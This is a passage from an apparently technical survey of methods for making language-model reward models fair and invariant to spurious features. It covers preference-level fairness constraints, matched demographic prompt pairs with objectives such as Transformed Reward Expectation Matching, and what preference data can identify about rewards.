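A theorem supports the approach under idealised conditions, where the qualities and spurious features are all yes-or-no variables, the true reward is a simple polynomial in the qualities, and each edit changes exactly one quality. The number of edits needed then grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The theorem also assumes that the qualities do not influence the spurious features, but Srivastava and colleagues say elsewhere that this can happen, for example when clarity affects length.

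### Fairness constraints on preferences

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, place constraints on the preference probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) instead of the reward, so each prompt's constant cancels. They offer three constraints:

- Demographic parity requires this probability to have the same average in every demographic group.
- Equalized odds requires the same separately for the pairs that the model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.
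- "Counterfactual fairness" requires equal averages among cases that share a permitted attribute, such as age.

The last constraint compares different groups of real cases, so it is not counterfactual in the sense of Kusner and colleagues. The constraints also differ from the usual group criteria because they always use the probability of the response that annotators preferred. Parity means that the model fits the annotators' choices equally well in every group. If annotators consistently preferred stereotyped answers, a model that learned this preference equally well for every group would satisfy parity.

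Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset with demographic information, and used them to choose answers to questions that can lead a model to rely on stereotypes. For Gemma-2-2B, the bias score on ambiguous questions was 14.7 before training, 6.8 with demographic parity, 13.0 with equalized odds and 10.6 with the third constraint. The third constraint gave the lowest bias for the other two models. The baselines were the original language models, not unconstrained reward models trained on PRISM, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the constraints.

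### Matched prompts

Demir and colleagues change the prompt instead of the response. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. One language model wrote the pairs, and another sorted them by a policy the researchers developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: the answers should match | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
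| Dependent: the answers should differ | 379 | Notable male or female filmmakers |
| Agnostic: either approach is reasonable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

They first checked how the swap changes the scores from a widely used type of reward model. They sampled responses to the invariant prompts, kept only those that contained no demographic words to swap, and scored each one under both versions of its prompt. Responses written for a white user scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the black one. Responses written for a black user also scored higher under the white prompt, but by only 0.153.

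The average of these figures, about 0.24, may come entirely from the arbitrary constants, but the constants cancel in the difference between the figures. That difference shows that the reward model prefers responses tailored to the group named in the prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a language model to answer the two groups differently, even though it compares only responses to the same prompt.

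Demir and colleagues tested four objectives that connect the two prompts, x and x′. Three use rewards, and two of those use a rule τ that swaps the demographic words in a response, turning "she should call her doctor" into "he should call his doctor".

Response Matching penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This also penalises harmless differences, such as pronouns.

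Reward Symmetrization averages a response's reward with the reward of its swapped version under the other prompt. A response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6 and still beats one that scores 5 and 5, so the objective doesn't penalise the gap between the two scores.

Reward Expectation Matching penalises the squared difference between the average rewards under x and x′. In practice, it adjusts the reward of each response. If responses to x average 2 points more than responses to x′, a response to x that scores 3 points above the others in its group loses α · 2 · 3, or 0.6 points when α = 0.1. The adjustment can close the gap partly by discouraging good answers to x, although the ordinary reward still encourages them. Because the penalty compares rewards across prompts, adding 2 to every reward under x would also create a gap of 2 without changing any response.

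Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes this problem by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. It minimises

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where y is a response to x and y′ a response to x′. A constant added under x now affects both averages in the first bracket and cancels. If the model answers both prompts in the same way apart from the swapped words, both brackets are zero. The converse fails, for the same reason that independence doesn't guarantee invariance. One group could get a mixture of excellent and poor answers and the other only average ones, with the same mean reward.

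### What the matched prompts achieved

The starting model was Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. It treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary fine-tuning with the reward model made it more helpful but more biased. Three language models judged the responses for differences in substance, assumed ability, tone and unnecessary comments about the user's group. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on all four. The transformed objective had the highest overall score, and all the objectives improved helpfulness by similar amounts.

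Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much less well on open-ended answers. When the prompt asked how to reach a savings goal, the answer for a white user included a statement that race was irrelevant, while the answer for a Black user included recommendations for Black-led financial organisations. Demir and colleagues report that the answers to paired prompts begin similarly but become less similar as they get longer. BBQ, one of the multiple-choice tests, did not distinguish any of the methods from ordinary fine-tuning.

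Every objective left the model less even-handed than it was at the start. The judges' scores measure this only indirectly, because each judge saw only one response and had to consider how the answer might differ for the other group. After correcting for chance, agreement between judges was only fair.

Demir and colleagues also trained on a mix of invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts, applying their objectives only to the invariant pairs. Answers to dependent prompts stayed about as good as the starting model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made them worse. But the model trained with the transformed objective answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently. It also showed as large a gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions as the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

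### What preferences and pairs identify

Suppose annotators have compared enough responses to every prompt, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The choices then determine the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, and so the whole reward apart from a constant c(x) for each prompt. Fine-tuning doesn't need the constants. Its usual objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the best solution is

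π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Adding c(x) multiplies every term for that prompt by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

However, the recovered reward includes the annotators' bias. If their score for a response is r*(x, y) + b(Z), where r* is the intended reward and b is a bonus that depends on the length Z, preferences alone can't separate r* from b. Separating them requires counterfactual pairs, which are responses to the same prompt that differ only in length, so any difference in their scores must come from b. With exact pairs that cover every length, a developer can subtract b and recover r* up to a constant for each prompt.

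This works only if the bias simply adds to the intended reward. Suppose instead that annotators overlook some of the errors in long responses:

| Annotators' score | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Good response | 2 | 2 |
| Bad response | 0 | 1 |

An invariant reward must give both bad responses the same score, but the pairs don't show whether that score should be 0, 1 or something in between. The choice matters if politeness is worth 1.5 points, because a polite bad answer would then lose to a blunt good one if the score is 0 but beat it if the score is 1. To settle this, the developer needs other information, such as experts' judgements of how serious the errors are.

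Pairs of prompts identify less than pairs of responses. Full invariance would require r(x, y) = r(x′, τ(y)), but preferences can't test this, because each prompt has its own constant. They can test whether

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r(x′, τ(y₁)) − r(x′, τ(y₂))

for all pairs of responses y₁ and y₂. By the formula for π, this is enough for fine-tuning to preserve invariance, if the starting model already answers both prompts in the same way apart from the swapped words. A developer still has to decide which prompts should satisfy the equation. Applied to the filmmakers, it would require the reward model to rank answers about men and women in the same order after swapping only words such as "he" and "she", even though a correct answer has to name different people.
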